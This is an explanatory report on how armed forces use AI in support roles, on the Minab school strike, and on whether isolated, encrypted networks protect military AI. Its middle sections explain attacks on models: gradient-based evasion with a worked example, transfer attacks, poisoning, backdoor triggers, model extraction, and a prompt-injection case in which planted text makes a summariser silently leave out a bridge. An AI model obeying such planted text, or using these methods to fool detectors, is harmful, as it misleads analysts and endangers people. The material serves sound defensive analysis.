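# AI in military support roles and the limits of network isolation as a defence against manipulation

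## What does AI do in armed forces besides firing weapons, and on what networks does it run?

Most of an armed force's work is support, meaning work that does not itself apply force. Most support work falls into four functions: navigation, such as working out where ships and vehicles are; intelligence, such as reading reports and photographs; logistics, such as ordering spare parts; and simulation, such as rehearsing operations. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) in all four. AI here means software that gets its behaviour largely from examples, unlike older programs, which followed rules that people wrote.

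Much of this software is moving onto networks with no ordinary connection to the internet, which some analysts find reassuring. They reason that an enemy who cannot reach a system has little chance to manipulate it, and that encryption in wartime reduces that chance further. The strength of this reasoning depends largely on what information these systems take in and where it comes from.

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in numbers that represent a photograph, a sentence or an engine temperature, and produces other numbers, which software turns into a label, a translation or a forecast. Training sets the parameters. A computer runs the model on many examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. The parameters usually stay fixed after training,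 so a finished model is a file that staff can copy onto a network that wasn't used to train it.

### The four functions

Navigation means estimating where something is and which way it is heading. Satellite receivers normally do this by timing radio signals from GPS or a similar system. When those signals fail, an aircraft relies on inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Adding up acceleration gives speed, and adding up speed gives distance, so small errors accumulate. In the simplest calculation, an accelerometer that reads a constant 0.001 metres per second squared too high produces a position error of ½ × 0.001 × t² metres after t seconds, or 180 metres after ten minutes.

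A trained model can limit this drift by matching images from a downward-looking camera against stored satellite pictures of the ground. It outputs a position and an estimate of how far off that position may be. A program called a filter then combines this position with estimates from the other sensors (sensor fusion), weighting each by the inverse of its expected squared error. If the inertial estimate is accurate to 100 metres and the image match to 10, the image match gets about 99 per cent of the weight. The autopilot acts on the result, usually without anyone checking it. One aircraft in current use that can navigate without satellites is Shield AI's V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone that Ukrainian forces have flown under Russian jamming (radio noise that drowns out the satellite signal).

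Intelligence work turns observations into statements about the other side. The usual tool for images is a detection model, which takes in an image as a grid of brightness values and draws boxes around parts of it, each with a label such as "truck" and a score between 0 and 1. Operators set a threshold, say 0.6, and the software displays only the boxes that score above it. Lowering the threshold makes the software miss fewer real trucks but mark more barns as trucks, and no setting eliminates both errors. Language models translate or summarise text, such as an intercepted conversation or two hundred field reports. They write the output piece by piece, choosing each word or part of a word by how probable it is given everything before it. An analyst is supposed to read the result before passing a judgement to a commander.

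The best-documented system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir. Maven brings satellite imagery, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals into one interface, and according to Air Force Times it then classifies targets, recommends weapons and generates strike packages. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). The AI chief of the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025) told Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. As a result, a wrong entry in Maven reaches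 everyone who used to consult those separate systems.

In logistics the inputs are more routine and more numerous: hours flown, past repairs, vibration readings, stock levels and delivery times. A model trained on a part's history estimates the chance that the part will fail within a given period. If each of 200 helicopters has a 3 per cent chance of needing a certain pump this month, planners should expect to need about six pumps, and would want nine or ten in stock to be fairly safe. Maintenance crews act on such forecasts by replacing parts early, and supply officers by moving stock forward. The US Air Force does this for its aircraft with PANDA, the Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant.

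Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). But Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the September conference that Harper covered that his staff were good at tactical uses and not yet good at connecting supply data back to manufacturers. Many of those manufacturers' records are on ordinary commercial networks.

A simulation starts from a map, lists of units, performance figures for weapons and sensors, and assumptions about how each side behaves. Software simulates the operation in small time steps, using random draws to decide events such as whether a radar detects an aircraft, and repeats the run hundreds or thousands of times. This produces a range of results for each plan. For example, one plan might reach the port within three days in 70 runs out of 100, and another in 55. Trained models can play the enemy, replace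 a slow physics calculation, or let a planner set up a run in plain English. AFSIM, the US Air Force's simulation framework, is a standard engine for these simulations, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory has connected language models to it in a project called GenWar.

Trainees, war-gamers and planning staffs use the results. Rehearsing a campaign is hard to separate from running one here. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 includes an "Agent Network" which, as analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai point out, serves campaign planning, battle management and decision support.

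### What "non-lethal" leaves out

People often call these functions non-lethal because none of them fires a weapon, which is accurate about the job but a poor guide to its consequences. A mistranslated phone call can send a patrol to the wrong house. Maven's core business is organising information, but officers also plan attacks in it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes how they do this by clicking, dragging and dropping, in minutes rather than the hours or days it used to take. The contracts don't clearly separate support from combat either. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, obtained the agreements that four AI companies signed with the Pentagon in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, and found that they cover prototypes for "warfighting" as well as for logistics and military intelligence.

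Stanley said that Maven helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That is about 340 targets a day, or about one every four minutes. The figure does not show how much the software contributed to choosing any one target, but it suggests there was little time to recheck them.

On that first day a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Minab School Strike* (Shrivastav) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that found more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children, while *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) puts the toll above 170.

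The outline of what went wrong emerged within two weeks. The school stood beside a military base, and its building had once been part of the base. The New York Times (2026) established from satellite pictures that the building was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016 and had since gained public entrances, a painted sports field and pink and blue walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps the US military develop targets, still coded the building as military when it passed the data to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. According to US press reports relayed by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), an American analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no link to the main military intelligence database.

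AI's share of the blame is disputed. According to the September reports relayed by 凤凰网, Pentagon investigators listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with faulty intelligence and old imagery. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence.

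Semafor's sources blame people. A human reviewer who had only the old information, and no reason to compare new pictures with old ones, would have seen little to doubt. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a harsher account from three sources who spoke to CNN. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Shrivastav's summary of Bloomberg's investigation also cites a rushed process and deep cuts to the teams responsible for protecting civilians.

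All these accounts agree that the record was out of date, but they differ about the warning. CNN's sources describe alerts that people overrode, while the September reports describe people who relied on the software to raise one. Both could be true if the platform with the alerts was not Maven, or if different staff worked in different ways. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported that members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July. By late September the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility. In these accounts, "AI error" would mean that the software passed on a false label already in the record. No model looked at a picture of a school and labelled it a barracks.

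Nobody has reported that Iran or anyone else tampered with the data, the model or the network. The case is still relevant to isolation because a trusted agency supplied the false label through an approved channel, and encryption would have delivered it unchanged. The correction was in a system that did not connect to the one where it was needed. An accident cannot show that an enemy could plant such a record, but this one shows that a wrong record can survive for about a decade inside a well-guarded system.

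### Networks, and what keeps them apart

Armed forces separate their networks in several ways. The strictest is an air gap, which keeps outsiders from reaching a system by leaving it with no connection to less trusted networks. Data crosses only when somebody deliberately moves it, for instance on a disc. Encryption protects messages that pass through places outsiders can reach, by scrambling them with a secret key so that an eavesdropper without the key cannot read them. Neither an air gap nor encryption ensures that the information in a message is true.

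Few military networks can be completely air-gapped, because their users need data from outside. Intelligence staff on a secret network, for example, need commercial satellite pictures, foreign news, weather data and software updates, nearly all of which come from less secret sources. Armed forces therefore use cross-domain transfer, the controlled movement of data between networks of different classification. A guard, a computer placed between two networks, checks each file's format, markings and any hidden content against a set of rules, then passes or blocks the file. Some guards pass data in one direction only. The term "isolated network" can cover any network separated from the internet by an air gap or by a few such guarded points, although the two arrangements do not isolate a network equally well.

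The United States runs three main military networks, plus some smaller ones. NIPRNet carries unclassified work and reaches the internet through monitored gateways, so it is not isolated. SIPRNet carries material up to secret, and JWICS carries material up to top secret. Both count as isolated networks, but neither is strictly air-gapped, because their encrypted traffic travels over long-distance lines shared with other traffic, and guards (systems that filter data transfers) connect them to less classified networks. Special access programmes add a further restriction by limiting particular projects to named people.

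The Defense Information Systems Agency grades cloud services, meaning computing that the military rents on a provider's machines, on a separate scale of Impact Levels (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*). Level 5 is the highest grade for sensitive but unclassified data, and Level 6 is for secret data. Sources disagree about Level 7. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems, while Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, writes that Levels 6 and 7 together go no higher than secret. The Breaking Defense reading seems likelier, if only because a separate level that added nothing above secret would have little purpose, and because Pentagon officials say openly that they want the same models on top-secret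 networks.

### What runs where

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, an unclassified portal where its staff can use commercial language models. At first it offered only Google's Gemini; OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model were added on 31 August 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that all three are cleared for Level 5, and that the Pentagon expects people to use ChatGPT for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. OpenAI had announced the arrangement in February, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), more than six months before ChatGPT became available. Other systems announced in this field may also take months to come into use.

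The reported user numbers are large but not fully consistent. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gave 1.3 million users after five months. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, put the total near 1.7 million at the start of July. On 22 September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, gave the same total, out of 3 million staff, and said roughly half a million used AI nearly every day (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Two days later Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly figure higher than Mazol's cumulative total. Mazol may have been quoting the July number. Either way, use has grown from the roughly 80,000 people in the department who, by Mazol's account, used generative AI when the present administration took office in January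 2025.

Using these tools does not mean that armed forces depend on them, however. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports one official's complaint that GenAI.mil could not connect to other software or work inside an email inbox, and that work that took four hours on government systems took twenty minutes with a commercial model at home. Some of the limits that make the official's tools slow also make them harder to abuse, since a model that cannot open an inbox cannot act on a malicious email that arrives there.

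On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks at Levels 6 and 7 for "lawful operational use". The companies are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, which joined a few hours after the rest. OpenAI and Google supply models, Reflection builds models whose parameters anyone may download, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle mostly provide the cloud that models run on. Breaking Defense reported that some of the companies already had contracts while others were still settling details, and that the Pentagon gave no start dates or payment figures.

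So the agreements permitted deployment but don't prove that it happened. Maven offers better evidence, because Anthropic's model Claude was already running inside it on classified networks before the Pentagon and the company fell out over contract terms. In September Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved to other suppliers' models, that all of Maven's had moved months earlier, and that Maven's users had tried both ChatGPT and Grok. Large commercial models therefore work on classified networks today, at least within Maven. But Mazol still used the future tense about spreading frontier models (the most capable ones on the market) across SIPRNet, JWICS and the special access programmes.

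Mazol told the same conference that the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres, and that secure computing power is one of its biggest shortages. He wants Congress to fund government-owned centres under a programme called AI Arsenal, along with computers in containers that can travel with troops. Until there are enough of these, most large models on secret networks will have been trained on unclassified data in a company's own buildings and then copied over as finished files. The 2025 contracts that Biddle obtained also include an information-sharing clause that sets up a two-way exchange of data between the companies and the military.

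### Other armed forces

Much less is public about other armed forces. Israel's military also uses Maven, according to five people familiar with the matter cited in a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). NATO bought a version in 2025 for its operational headquarters. Ukraine differs most from the American pattern. Its Delta system combines drone video and field reports into a shared map, with software that automatically marks vehicles in the video. Soldiers open it on tablets and phones over commercial links, including Starlink satellites. Ukraine gave up a good deal of isolation so that soldiers in the trenches could see the map.

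China's armed forces publish research on AI but little about how they use it day to day. In 2024 researchers with ties to the People's Liberation Army described ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool they had built on a freely available model from the American company Meta, but their paper covers a prototype and does not show that any unit relies on it. The Fudan University analysts write about the United States, where they see frontier models, cloud infrastructure and operational data becoming permanently integrated inside classified networks. No comparable account of the Chinese military's networks seems to be public, and none of these countries publishes user counts or security grades as American officials do. The evidence on AI in isolated networks is therefore mostly American, and it is a poor guide to a force that, like Ukraine's, uses commercial links in combat.

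## How can an AI system be manipulated, and what access does each method need?

The record that marked the Minab school as military was wrong by accident, but an enemy can also cause errors in an AI system deliberately, either by altering what a finished model takes in or by interfering while it is still in training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts the known attacks by these two stages, and by what the attacker wants, knows and controls. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes this taxonomy, and the current edition dates from March 2025. Five of its attacks matter most for military support work: evasion, poisoning, backdoors, prompt injection and model extraction.

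Manipulating an AI system differs from ordinary hacking, in which an intruder exploits a mistake in a program's code and a programmer then fixes it. Some attacks on AI systems don't involve breaking into a computer. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) explains that a model's weaknesses generally come from the interaction of its training data with the training algorithm. Removing one may require expensive retraining, may make the model worse at its ordinary job, and may not be possible at all. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American policy institute RAND, examines generative AI systems (those that produce text or images) component by component and identifies 31 classes of weakness, most of them fundamentally unlike ordinary software flaws.

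### Evasion

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a finished model misreads it. The model itself is undamaged and goes on working normally for every other input. The best-known recipe is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original input, written as a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, and x′ is the altered version. The loss L measures how far the model's output is from the right answer. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry for each number in x, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that number rises. The model's parameters, which training adjusts to reduce the loss, stay fixed. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 for up and −1 for down, and ε is the size of the change to each number. The attack therefore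 adjusts the input to increase the loss.

Take a toy truck detector with four brightness values as its input, each between 0 and 1. It multiplies them by the weights w = (2, −1, 3, −2), adds up the results, subtracts 0.5, and reports a truck if the score is above zero. For a picture of a truck with x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7), the score is

(2 × 0.6) − (1 × 0.4) + (3 × 0.5) − (2 × 0.7) − 0.5 = 0.4

so the detector correctly reports a truck. The usual loss for such a classifier, when "truck" is the right answer, is L = log(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the score. Its gradient is −w / (1 + eˢ), which here comes to about −0.4 × w, or (−0.8, 0.4, −1.2, 0.8). The signs are (−1, +1, −1, +1). With ε = 0.1 the altered picture is x′ = (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.8), and its score is

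(2 × 0.5) − (1 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.4) − (2 × 0.8) − 0.5 = −0.4

The classifier no longer detects the truck. No brightness value changed by more than 0.1, but all four changes lowered the score, by a total of 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.8. Random changes of the same size would partly cancel out and, on average, leave the score unchanged. For a linear classifier like this one, which only multiplies and adds, no other set of changes within ±0.1 lowers the score further.

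Real pictures have far more inputs, which makes the attack stronger. Shifting each of n inputs by ε moves the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights. If a picture has 10,000 pixels and the weights average 0.1 in size, shifting every pixel by one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale moves the score by about 3.9, and nobody would notice the change. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, using a much larger ε of 0.25. Its error rate rose from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent, although people could still read the digits.

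The method also works on deep networks, which are not linear, and researchers disagree about why. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks behave almost linearly around any given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that a picture and its altered version usually lie in different linear regions, and that the network's output bends more often along the attack's direction than along a random one. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes a rival explanation, that models rely on patterns that predict the label but that small changes can destroy. Under either explanation, a model can be very accurate on ordinary pictures and still be easy to fool.

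### Attacking a model from outside

The calculation above needs the detector's weights, so it is a white-box attack, meaning one made with full knowledge of the model. There are two main ways to carry out a black-box attack, which is made without access to the model's inner workings.

One method is to query the model by sending it inputs and looking at the outputs. If the model returns scores, the attacker can nudge the input and estimate the gradient from how the score changes. If it returns only labels, the attacker can search for the point where the label flips. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

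The other way needs no contact with the target during preparation. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it, and uses the resulting input against the target. If the target also misreads the input, the attack has transferred. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes a setup in which the attacker has the substitute's parameters and sends the target "zero queries" while preparing the attack.

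The toy detector shows why transfer is common. The attack used only the signs of the weights, so a substitute with weights (1.5, −0.5, 2, −3) would produce the same altered picture, even though every weight differs from the real detector's. If the substitute had the wrong sign on its second weight, the real detector's score would still fall to −0.2 and it would miss the truck. A wrong sign on the third and most important weight would leave the score at 0.2, and the attack would fail. Models trained for the same job tend to learn the same informative features, so a substitute is likely to have the right signs on the weights that matter most.

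Goodfellow and colleagues found evidence for this. They altered images of digits to fool a deep network, then gave them to a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time. For a network of a very different design, the figure was 54.3 per cent. They also combined twelve networks into one classifier. Its error rate was 91.1 per cent on digits altered to fool all twelve networks, and 87.9 per cent on digits altered to fool only one. However, all twelve had learned from the same small, tidy set of digits, which is close to ideal for transfer.

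An enemy would find a military model harder to attack. In *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025), transfer requires the substitute and the target to perform the same task. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) notes that transfer attacks, however often they work, are not guaranteed to succeed. Musser and colleagues warn that an attack may also fail against a version that its users have retrained or adjusted locally.

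Choosing a good substitute is partly guesswork too. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 models, all with built-in defences, by how well they withstood white-box attack, and checked whether the more robust models made better substitutes. The correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 depending on the attack, so some were sizeable but their direction was inconsistent. How much an attacker's knowledge helps against a particular target therefore has to be measured, which RAND has attempted.

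### Pixels and objects

An attacker has to change the image file to shift every pixel by one brightness step. They could do this by breaking into the network or by tampering with the picture before it arrives, for instance at a commercial satellite company. A guard that checks a file's format and markings would probably let the altered picture through.

Changing a physical object requires access only to that object, but it is harder to do well than changing a digital image. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* explains that a camera loses fine detail when it turns the object into pixels. Distance, viewing angle and light alter the pattern further. A physical pattern therefore has to be coarser than a digital one and work from many viewpoints. Attackers simulate many views, with different rotations, blurs and lighting, and choose the pattern that gives the highest average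 loss across them. NIST's taxonomy calls this expectation over transformation.

Researchers have used physical objects to fool image recognition systems. Vassilev and colleagues describe black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs, and printed spectacle frames that let the wearer evade face recognition or pass for someone else. The Belfer Center describes a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from any angle. Detection models, such as those that search aerial photographs for vehicles, are harder to fool than classifiers because they examine many overlapping boxes at different scales, and the pattern has to work in all of them.

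Outside the laboratory, attackers usually use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers reviewed 4,600 samples that a commercial tool for detecting fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 evasion attempts, in which attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without calculating any gradients. Militaries used similar deception long before AI. In 1944 the Allies set up inflatable tanks in England, and German analysts studying aerial photographs mistook them for an army preparing to land at Calais.

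### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from. Suppose a maintenance program replaces a pump when its vibration reading passes a threshold, which is set halfway between the average for healthy pumps (4) and the average for pumps about to fail (8). The threshold is therefore 6. An attacker adds ten false records to the ninety for healthy pumps, each with a reading of 14 and the label "healthy". The healthy average rises to 5 and the threshold to 6.5, so crews now leave a pump that reads 6.3 in place.

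Poisoning that lowers a model's overall accuracy usually shows up in routine accuracy checks. Targeted poisoning, which changes the output for only a few chosen inputs, is much harder to catch. Some attacks also work without control of the labels. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies the examples and the victim labels them honestly.

An enemy could do something similar without access to a database. The Belfer Center points out that data can come from reliable equipment, sit in secure storage and still mislead, because somebody arranged the scene that the equipment recorded. For example, an air force that knows when satellites pass over could park its bombers beside fuel trucks each time, so that a model trained on those pictures learns to identify bombers by the trucks. This would be slow and uncertain, since the enemy can't know which pictures will end up in the training set.

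The documented real-world cases of poisoning involve models that kept learning after release. Microsoft took down its Tay chatbot in 2016, less than a day after launch, because users had taught it to misbehave. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to confuse Gmail's spam filter. A model with fixed parameters does not have this weakness, but some models need regular retraining as machinery wears and conditions change. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors in industrial control that relearn what normal sensor signals look like, so an attacker who feeds in false signals during retraining can hide a later attack.

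A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In BadNets, a 2017 experiment, researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as a class they had chosen. The model learned to put any image with the patch in that class. A truck detector with a backdoor might find every truck except those with a certain square painted on the roof. It would pass its acceptance tests unless a tester happened to include a truck with that square.

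According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the later inputs. Control over the inputs can be easy to get, since triggers can be physical objects, such as the sunglasses and earrings used in one face-recognition experiment. A supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier's systems, can also plant a backdoor without touching the data by altering the parameters or the training code directly.

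### Prompt injection

Language models are open to an attack that involves no mathematics. A user asks the model to summarise a report, and the software joins the request and the report into a single stream of text. Nothing in that stream reliably separates the instructions from the material to work on. Prompt injection takes advantage of this: an attacker places text in the material, and the model then treats it as an instruction. (NIST's taxonomy calls this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from attacks by the person using the model.)

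An analyst might ask a model to summarise two hundred field reports, one of which quotes a captured leaflet. The leaflet contains an instruction in small print for any system summarising it not to mention a certain bridge. If the model complies, the analyst receives a fluent summary with no sign that the bridge was left out. Researchers have used injected text to make models summarise sources wrongly, hide some sources, and give answers the attacker chose. An attacker can put the text in a part of a document that people don't see, or encode it and instruct the model to decode it.

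Other versions steal information. Researchers have shown that injected text could make a model in an email program forward messages to an attacker, or send a user's files to a web address the attacker controls. An air gap blocks these thefts because they need a route out of the network, but the false summary needs no such route because the harm happens when the analyst reads it.

### Model extraction

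Model extraction means working out a model's parameters or design from its answers. If the toy truck detector reports its score, five queries are enough to find all its parameters. An input of (0, 0, 0, 0) returns −0.5, which is the constant. An input of (1, 0, 0, 0) returns 1.5, so the first weight is 2, and three more queries give the other weights.

Deep networks are harder to extract. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that exact extraction is impossible, and that finding even an equivalent model is computationally prohibitive in general. However, researchers have recovered one layer of commercial language models through queries alone, and a rough copy may be a good enough substitute for building evasion attacks.

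An attacker can also obtain a model without querying it, by copying the model file. Researchers have also reconstructed simple neural networks from the electromagnetic signals that the hardware gives off. This method would work on a computer with no network connection, but the attacker would need a sensor close to the machine, and a large language model is far more complex than those simple networks.

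### Access and the air gap

The table sorts the methods by the access they require. The last column shows whether an air gap denies that access to an outside enemy.

| Access the enemy has | What it makes possible | Does an air gap remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to the network | Every method here: altering inputs, records or the model file, querying the model, copying its weights | **Mostly.** It stops remote entry, but not insiders or infected discs |
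| Ability to query the model | Black-box evasion by trial and error; model extraction | **Partly.** It protects the isolated copy, but not a version on public sale |
| A copy of the weights | White-box evasion; private rehearsal of other attacks | **Partly.** It hinders theft from the isolated network, but not from the developer, and is irrelevant if the weights are public |
| Influence over training data, or over the model before delivery | Poisoning; planting a backdoor | **No,** if the data or the model comes from outside |
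| Only the ability to change what sensors and analysts will see | Physical evasion built on a substitute; backdoor triggers; prompt injection in documents; staged scenes that may become training data | **No** |

The two rows marked "partly" depend on which model the armed force uses. A model that it built itself and never released is hard for outsiders to query or copy. But the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements cover commercial models that the public can also use, as well as Reflection's downloadable ones. An enemy can practise on those for as long as it likes. If the military has adjusted its own copy on secret data, the public version is a close substitute rather than an exact match, so an attack that works on the public version may not work on the military's.

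Estimates of how difficult these attacks are can differ depending on whether they include the work of getting access to the model. The Belfer Center calls evasion relatively easy for an attacker who already has the model. A RAND guide, reprinted in TRANSCEND Media Service's *The AI Threat Landscape* (2026), counts the work of getting access, and treats the need for deep access, such as to the weights, as a mark of high difficulty. An air gap makes it harder to get the model, but does little to hinder an attacker who already has it.

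An enemy with only the access in the bottom row also has trouble telling whether an attack has worked. Someone attacking a public website can try a thousand variations and keep the one that succeeds, but an enemy who repaints a vehicle to fool a model on an air-gapped network never sees the model's output and has to judge from what the other side does next, such as whether it bombs the vehicle. A backdoor reduces this uncertainty, because a supplier who plants one can test the trigger before delivering the model.

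## Why are isolation and wartime encryption expected to stop most attacks?

An attacker who can send a model a thousand inputs can usually find one that fools it. An attacker who can't send any has to guess. The case for isolation starts from this difference, and different researchers and agencies defend different parts of it. At its strongest, it has four steps:

1. An enemy outside the network cannot query the model, read its weights or write to its inputs. In the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a committee advising the US Air Force concluded that the likeliest risks to an AI system come through cyber access to its data, model, software or output. The committee called limiting that access the first line of defence. RAND likewise assumes, in its work on intelligence systems, that an attacker has to operate from outside the network.

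2. Some messages have to leave the network's own buildings, such as a report from a ship. Encryption stops an enemy from reading them, and authentication lets the receiver reject any that an enemy has altered. The US National Security Agency (NSA) sets the encryption rules for America's classified networks. According to the NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, traditional encryption protects networks from adversaries today.

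3. Forces at war cut connections further. Ships restrict their radio transmissions so that the enemy can't locate them, commanders suspend routine message traffic, and administrators can close transfer points that they keep open in peacetime. Each closed link is one route fewer for an attacker.

4. An intruder who did get in would have simpler and more damaging options than fooling a model. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, argue that ordinary cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones. Both work at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They point out that many published attacks rely on gradient calculations and may fail outside the laboratory, while an intruder can simply slow the system down or flood it with false alarms.

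If this is right, an enemy can't manipulate the model without getting inside the network, and once inside has little need for sophisticated mathematical attacks. Armed forces should then spend money on guarding the network rather than hardening the model.

### How much rarity is worth

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) quantify a civilian version of this conclusion in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They compare an ordinary model with a robust one, which is trained to resist altered inputs. Robust models usually make more mistakes on normal inputs, and training one can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation.

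Suppose the ordinary model is right a fraction A of the time, a fraction p of all inputs are attacks, and every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. Its total error rate is then (1 − p)(1 − A) + p. The robust model is less accurate by an amount z, but attacks don't make it any worse, so its error rate is 1 − A + z. The two rates are equal when

z = A × p

If a model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of its inputs are attacks, replacing it with a robust model is worthwhile only if the robust model is at least 94.05 per cent accurate. If isolation cut attacks to one input in 10,000, the robust model's accuracy would have to be within a hundredth of a percentage point of the original's, and hardly any robust models would be that close. Raff and colleagues also expect attackers to take less interest in models that a company uses internally.

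This calculation treats all errors as equally costly. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that an error an attacker has chosen may cost far more than a random one, and armed forces have particular reason to worry about that. A detector that misses a random truck does little harm, whereas one that misses the missile launchers an enemy has specially painted could lose a battle. If an attacker's error costs r times as much as an ordinary one, their equation gives

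z = r × p × A / (1 − p + r × p)

With r = 1,000 and attacks still at one input in 10,000, z rises to about 0.086, so the robust model would be worth using even if its accuracy fell to 86.4 per cent. Isolation may make attacks very rare, but a less accurate robust model can still be worth using when the enemy chooses which errors to cause.

### What an intruder would do

Smith and Ingram's comparison shows which method an intruder would probably use, but it gives no reason to think the intruder would leave the model alone, as the argument requires. They also write that cyber attackers are shifting from aims such as gaining wider access to a network towards manipulating what AI systems produce. An intruder can do this by editing the model's parameters, without calculating any gradients.

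A less damaging attack can be more useful to an enemy because it can go unnoticed for longer. Users notice within minutes if an intruder crashes a server, but they may not notice for weeks if the intruder makes a detector miss one type of launcher. An enemy who wants to deceive a commander would probably tamper with the detector.

Smith and Ingram also assume in their comparison that the attacker has cyber access. An enemy without it can't use the easier method and has to rely on decoys, painted patterns and text planted in documents. The National Academies committee had similar priorities, writing that familiar threats such as software flaws and insiders often dominate the new ones that AI brings. But it listed camouflage, concealment and deception as ways to attack an Air Force AI system that has strong cyber defences.

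### What disconnection costs

Closing a link also cuts off the data it carried. A submarine can manage without fresh data for weeks, but an intelligence headquarters choosing hundreds of targets a day cannot. Ukraine, for example, runs its Delta system over commercial links during a major war. Wartime disconnection is therefore plausible for some units and unlikely for others.

An isolated model also goes out of date. The National Academies committee warned that AI is very sensitive to gradual changes in its inputs, such as a changing landscape in satellite images, dirt on a sensor or an update to the sensor's software. Staff may have to bring in new data or a new version of the model to keep it accurate, which reopens a route into the network.

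### What encryption protects

Encryption, in the usual broad sense, provides secrecy, integrity and proof of the sender. The cipher provides secrecy by scrambling the message. The most widely used cipher is AES, in which both sides hold the same key.

Authentication provides integrity and proof of the sender. The sender calculates a short string of bits, called a tag, from the key and the message, and attaches it. The receiver repeats the calculation. If the two tags match, the message almost certainly came from someone who holds the key and has not been changed since. A digital signature does the same job with a pair of keys. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

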